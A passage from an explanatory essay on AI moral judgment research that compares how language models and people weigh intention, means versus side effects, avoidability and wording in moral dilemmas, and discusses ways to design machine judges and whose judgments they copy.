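On the Harvard website, 56% of participants said that Ned, who needs the train to hit a man, may turn it onto the loop, and 72% said the same of Oscar, who doesn't. A model that always called both acts permissible would agree with the majority in both cases without distinguishing harm as a means from harm as a side effect. If a model instead answered "permissible" 20% of the time for Ned and 36% for Oscar, it would disagree with the majority in both cases but show the same 16-point difference as the participants.

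Researchers therefore calculate, for people and for the model separately,

effect of a factor = average answer with the factor − average answer without it

The effect of the harm being a means is −16 percentage points for both people and the model that disagrees with them, but zero for the model that agrees with them.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how changes to a moral dilemma affect the judgments of 22 models and 132 people. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill a gang's leader. Each variation spelled out the benefit of breaking the moral rule, described the suffering vividly, or replaced the strangers with the agent's family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. People reacted most when family was involved (12 points) and least when the benefit was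 spelled out (8 points), whereas most models reacted most to the benefit.

Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not always react to the changes as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's verdicts on half the dilemmas, but its reactions to the family versions were almost unrelated to theirs (a correlation of 0.09). People judged only 20 dilemmas, so these correlations are rough. A correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and only three of the 18 reported for each company's best-matching model are higher. The study also didn't vary intention.

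### Tests of means and unavoidable harm

The tests from 2023 and 2024 that did address intention used models that are now long outdated. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took 62 moral stories from four psychology papers and asked 25 people per story whether the act was permissible. Experts marked features of each story, such as whether the harm was a means to an end, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent used personal force.

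OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the same answer as people (yes, no or divided) for 42% of the stories, more than any other model tested. A program that always answered "divided" would have scored 47%, because people were divided over 29 of the 62 stories. Still, given one story that people clearly approved of and one that they clearly condemned, GPT-4 would rank the two correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

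GPT-4, ChatGPT and an early version of Anthropic's Claude were much more lenient when the harm would have happened anyway, which suggests that their answers depended on the outcome of the alternative. No model was clearly more lenient toward harm as a side effect than toward harm as a means, but this is weak evidence that the distinction didn't affect their answers. The two groups of stories differed in other ways too, and with only 62 stories, an effect as small as the one between Ned and Oscar would be easy to miss.

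In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by writing eight versions of each story. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would close a place that residents love. The versions differ in whether the closure is a means to her goal or a side effect, whether it will happen anyway because of a city mandate, and whether Noor renovates the park herself or fails to stop a colleague from doing so. GPT-4 filled in the details from a template, so the stories were new, and 100 people rated versions of ten of them. The table shows how each change affected their average ratings.

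| Change to the story | How permissible the act was | How far the agent intended the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means, not a side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Harm is avoidable, not unavoidable | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Agent acts instead of failing to prevent | +0.08 | +0.03 |

GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's judgments shifted in the same direction as people's when harm was used as a means to an end and when it was avoidable. Like people, the models did not judge causing harm by acting more harshly than failing to prevent it. Their ratings of intention matched people's less closely than their ratings of permissibility did, partly because they often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating when asked whether the agent intended the harm.

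GPT-4 distinguished means from side effects here but not clearly in *MoCa*. The controlled design may have revealed an effect that the older stories obscured. But Noor's story contains the words "as a means to", so neither people nor models had to work out her plan. When GPT-4 wrote both versions together, it could not reliably keep means and side effects apart, so the researchers had to request them separately.

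Avoidability had a larger effect than means on both ratings, for people as well as models. But a city mandate is only one way to change the alternatives. Neither study added an option such as the unlocked door in Ana's case, or varied how much the agent would have had to give up to choose the alternative.

### Exaggerated human patterns

People call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one, a pattern known as the Knobe effect. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 80 short scenarios to look for this effect in models from Meta (Llama), Mistral and Google (Gemma). In one scenario, Bill knows that a gadget will kill babies but doesn't care, and releases it to meet a deadline. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally the agent caused the result. The human ratings used for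 comparison come from an earlier study in which 22 people judged 20 of the scenarios.

| | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama 8B, before fine-tuning | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 8B, after | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 9B, before | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
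| Gemma 9B, after | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 27B, before | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 27B, after | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

After fine-tuning, every model showed the effect, and in the largest it was nearly twice as strong as in people. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on human preferences amplifies an asymmetry that is barely visible beforehand. Part of the change may have a simpler explanation. A model without fine-tuning has not learned to answer questions, and if its output barely depends on the question, it will rate every story near the middle of the scale. The averages before fine-tuning all lie between 3.5 and 5.6, which fits this explanation.

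The researchers also replaced the activity in one layer of a fine-tuned model with that layer's activity from before fine-tuning. At the most effective layer, the gap almost disappeared, while scores on general tests changed little on average. They take this as evidence that the bias has a specific location. But the replacement discards what the earlier fine-tuned layers had computed, so the bias could arise in that layer or any earlier one.

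Models exaggerate other human preferences too. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* uses *Moral Machine* dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. It reports that GPT-4's preference for saving more lives is over 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people, where 1 means always choosing the larger group. For sparing people who obey the law, the figures are 0.6 and 0.3. Some of this gap may arise because a model answers more uniformly than people do. If 80% of people prefer one option and 20% the other, their average preference is 0.6, but a model that sides with the majority every time scores 1. The model would exaggerate the average without having a stronger preference than most individuals do.

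Models also differ from one another. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the two most familiar trolley cases to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never advised pushing the man off the footbridge. o1-mini advised pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1% of the time. Like people, both models endorsed pulling the lever more often than pushing the man, but their rates for the lever differed far more than those of any two countries are likely to.

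*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found the same contrast in most of the models it tested. These models justified it by citing intention and the wrongness of using a person as an instrument. Most people on the Harvard site couldn't justify their answers nearly as well. But the models' training data presumably includes the work of philosophers who discuss these cases, so a good explanation is weak evidence that the principle it cites produced the verdict. Mikhail's advice to vary the stories instead of trusting the explanations therefore applies even more to models.

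### Sensitivity to the wrong changes

A change in a model's answer is hard to interpret if trivial rewording would also change the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave a small Llama 2 model dilemmas about a self-driving car and changed the names of the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This almost entirely reversed the model's apparent preferences, because it nearly always chose "(B)" when it gave a valid answer. Researchers who saw only one version would have mistaken what was mostly a response to a label for a preference about whose lives to save.

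Larger models have a related problem. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with Americans. In the first study, with 285 participants and 22 dilemmas, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 were more biased towards inaction than people were. In a second study, with 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", however the question was phrased.

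If a doctor can save a patient by breaking a promise, a language model biased toward answering "no" may give that answer both when asked whether she should break the promise and when asked whether she should keep it. A model that gives both answers is not basing them on a comparison of her two alternatives. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the biases persisted in more natural situations. *OMIT the Action* (2026) criticizes the earlier measurement of the preference for inaction because it used only 13 pairs of stories and few families of models.

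Models can also fail in the opposite way, by overlooking a change that matters. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) took 30 published moral scenarios on which models' ratings closely matched people's, then changed a few words. People thought much better of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners than of one to free rightfully convicted prisoners, but models rated the two about equally. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama 3.1 model and Centaur. These models may have matched people on the original scenarios because those scenarios, or very similar ones, were in their training data.

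Researchers can reduce the first problem by averaging over different wordings. Sauter and Schirmer asked each question in three forms and with the options in both orders, ten times each. New stories help with the second problem if they differ from the published ones in more than names. Averaging doesn't solve everything, because some changes of wording carry moral information. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models blamed narrators more when they criticized themselves, and that attempts at self-justification backfired. A narrator's admission that "I always do this" may be evidence of negligence rather than just rhetoric.

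### Accidents, attempts and negligence

None of these studies varies the agent's belief and the outcome independently, as the four stories about Grace do. Ned and Oscar both know what will happen, so models' verdicts on trolley cases are little evidence of whether a model would excuse an accidental poisoner. To excuse Grace, a model must first recognize that she falsely believes the powder is sugar.

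Early models sometimes only seemed to recognize false beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes Ullman's 2023 experiments with a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that someone who finds the bag will expect chocolate. But when Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to account for the person being able to see the popcorn. GPT-4 did better on 40 new false-belief tasks, solving about as many as six-year-olds do.

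*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the leading models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests, though small changes can still disrupt their performance. It also describes a study of two smaller models by Zhu and colleagues, who could tell from the models' internal activity both what a character believed and what was actually true. A model that distinguishes the two has the information it needs to recognize an accident. But like the brain scans of people reading about Grace, this finding doesn't show how much the belief contributes to a moral verdict.

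Ullman's method would adapt well to moral judgment. Researchers could keep the "sugar" label on the jar but have Grace watch a chemist fill it with poison. A model that has learned to excuse people who trust labels would excuse her, while one that judges her by what she knows would not. To test judgments of negligence, researchers could have her falsely believe that the jar holds sugar and vary whether a warning was in plain sight. Each version would need a harmless ending and a fatal one, to show whether the model, like people, rates her as more careless when somebody dies.

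Some recent work separates the kinds of judgment that such a test would need to distinguish. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives models separate tasks about responsibility and blame, and records the steps in between, including causation, mental states, control and mitigating circumstances. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models and people about patients who had harmed their own health. Models and people held the patients about equally responsible for their behaviour, but models without built-in step-by-step reasoning held them less responsible for the resulting disease and for losing access to treatment. The gap between models with and without such reasoning was widest on losing treatment, the question closest to punishment. Testing only whether models and people agree on responsibility for behaviour would have missed this difference.

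### Three ways to build a machine judge

One way to make a machine judge is to train it on large collections of people's moral judgments, as Jiang and colleagues did with Delphi, which they presented in 2021. People often can't state the principles they use, so a system trained this way may learn excuses and exceptions that nobody would have thought to write down. It also works with ordinary language.

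But training of this kind rewards the right verdict regardless of how the system reached it. If most accidents in the examples include the word "oops", the system may learn to excuse any action described with that word. Delphi agreed with people on only 23% of the *MoCa* stories, although the margin of error is about 11 points and people were divided on nearly half of those stories. A system trained this way also picks up the outlook of whoever supplied the examples. Oh and Demberg cite a study by Fraser and colleagues suggesting that Delphi's principles match liberal Western views, with autonomy ranked above community.

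Designers can instead build this structure into a program, using formulas like those for blame and intention. Then anyone can trace a verdict to its inputs, and changing the weight of intention takes one edit. The difficulty has always been turning real situations into those inputs. A program with a perfect definition of negligence can still fail to recognize it when a child is left alone in a bath. According to *Rethinking Machine Ethics* (2023), earlier attempts to give machines moral principles struggled because the machines could not understand abstract guidance.

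A third approach divides the work between a language model and a cognitive model. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, point out that formal models of moral judgment are easy to interpret but can't take a written story as input. In the paper's 2023 version, a language model picks out the morally relevant features of a case and a cognitive model uses them to predict people's judgments. The MIT thesis *Towards a neuro-symbolic approach to moral judgment* works towards a similar system for a single question on which people disagree.

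For the woman who sees a swimmer in trouble, the language model would list her options and estimate how likely each is to save him and how much she would have to sacrifice. The blame formula would then use these estimates to calculate how much she is to blame. If the verdict seems wrong, people can check whether the system misread the story or weighed it badly, which they can't easily do with Delphi. They could also hide the ending while the language model estimates the risk, which they can't do with human judges who already know what happened. The model then couldn't conclude from a death that the danger was obvious.

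The list is the weak point, because the formula cannot detect what the language model leaves out. If the model leaves out the lifebelt on the shore, the woman will seem almost blameless. Nie and colleagues found that one 2022 model identified the moral features of their stories correctly 71% of the time. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would get all five features right in fewer than one story in five. Newer models should do much better, but even rare omissions matter if they tend to favour the same people.

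The inputs can also reintroduce moral judgment. If asked whether Bill killed the babies "intentionally", the fine-tuned Gemma 27B will answer yes largely because the result is bad. A formula that then adds a penalty for the bad result counts that result twice. It would be safer to ask separately what Bill was trying to achieve and what he foresaw.

A simpler compromise has the language model make the judgment but guides its reasoning. Jin, Levine and colleagues did this in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) to bring models' answers closer to people's. This takes less work than building a separate cognitive model and handles unusual cases better. But a language model can work through every step about intention and alternatives and still reach a verdict that doesn't follow from them.

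### Whose judgments to copy

Psychology can show designers which features of a case people respond to, how strongly, and how much this depends on the question. For instance, outcome counts for much more in ratings of punishment than in ratings of wrongness, which is a reason not to mix the two in one set of training data. But this doesn't show whether outcome *should* count for more. Even if most people punish the unlucky driver more severely, a designer needs a further premise, such as that a public institution should follow the public's sense of justice, to conclude that a machine ought to recommend the same.

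There are good reasons to accept a premise like that. People subject to a machine's judgments can predict and contest them more easily if the same excuses count in those judgments as in their own. Human judgment also reflects long experience with accidents, lies and bad excuses, whereas a designer's own theory may fail as soon as an unexpected case arises. And because philosophers disagree about which theory is right, building one into a machine would impose it on everyone who rejects it.

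Kanwal and colleagues argue against making machines copy human moral judgments. If those judgments reflect limited time and attention, a machine that imitates them will inherit limits it need not have. Distracted adults, for example, condemn accidents more harshly, and few people would want a machine to do the same. Kanwal and colleagues would rather build systems whose moral reasoning improves as their capacity grows. But their framework measures improvement against a fixed moral objective, which somebody has to choose.

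Nie and colleagues give another example where copying people may be undesirable. People found a harmful act more permissible when it also saved the agent's own life, while several of the larger models leaned towards helping others. The researchers suggest that we may want this difference, since a model has no life to save. For the same reason, they report "agreement" with people rather than accuracy. They also note that people want others to be more altruistic than they are themselves, so a designer has to decide whether to copy how people act or how they judge.

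People don't endorse all their own judgments. For example, people who read only one of the two bath stories blamed the mother more if her son drowned, but most people who compared the two mothers blamed them equally. A designer could therefore train the machine on judgments people make after comparing similar cases. This would reduce the influence of luck on blame without appealing to any moral theory. It would give less guidance about punishment, because people disagreed more about that even after comparing the mothers.

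It also doesn't help where societies differ. Indo-Fijians judged failed attempts to do harm worse than accidents, while Yasawans judged them slightly less bad. A model trained equally on both groups might settle on a view in between, which neither group holds. With more data from one group, it would move towards that group's view. Almost all the available data come from a few countries.

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared 19 models in more than 100 languages with 40 million human responses. Most models did not match people's preferences closely, though they did about as well in less common languages as in widely used ones. The dilemmas were about whom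 to save, so the results don't show whether models give intention the right weight for each society.

Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with other researchers, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI used around the world needs a standard that allows for moral pluralism. They also want tests of whether a model responds to the morally relevant considerations or only imitates the right answer. A report from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision where this would matter. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise object to scoring models against a supposedly correct verdict and would assess the models' reasoning instead. On that approach, a model could pass by explaining why a Yasawan and a Californian might reasonably disagree about the accident.

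A court or hospital usually needs one answer. Designers could let each institution set the weights openly, which is easiest with a structured model. Sauter and Schirmer found that they could also make a language model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activity. They suggest that a legal system might want less of this sensitivity and a personal assistant more. But before applying anyone's weights, the system must decide which alternatives the agent had, and communities disagree about this too. Families in different countries, for example, may disagree about whether a son could have refused his father's order.
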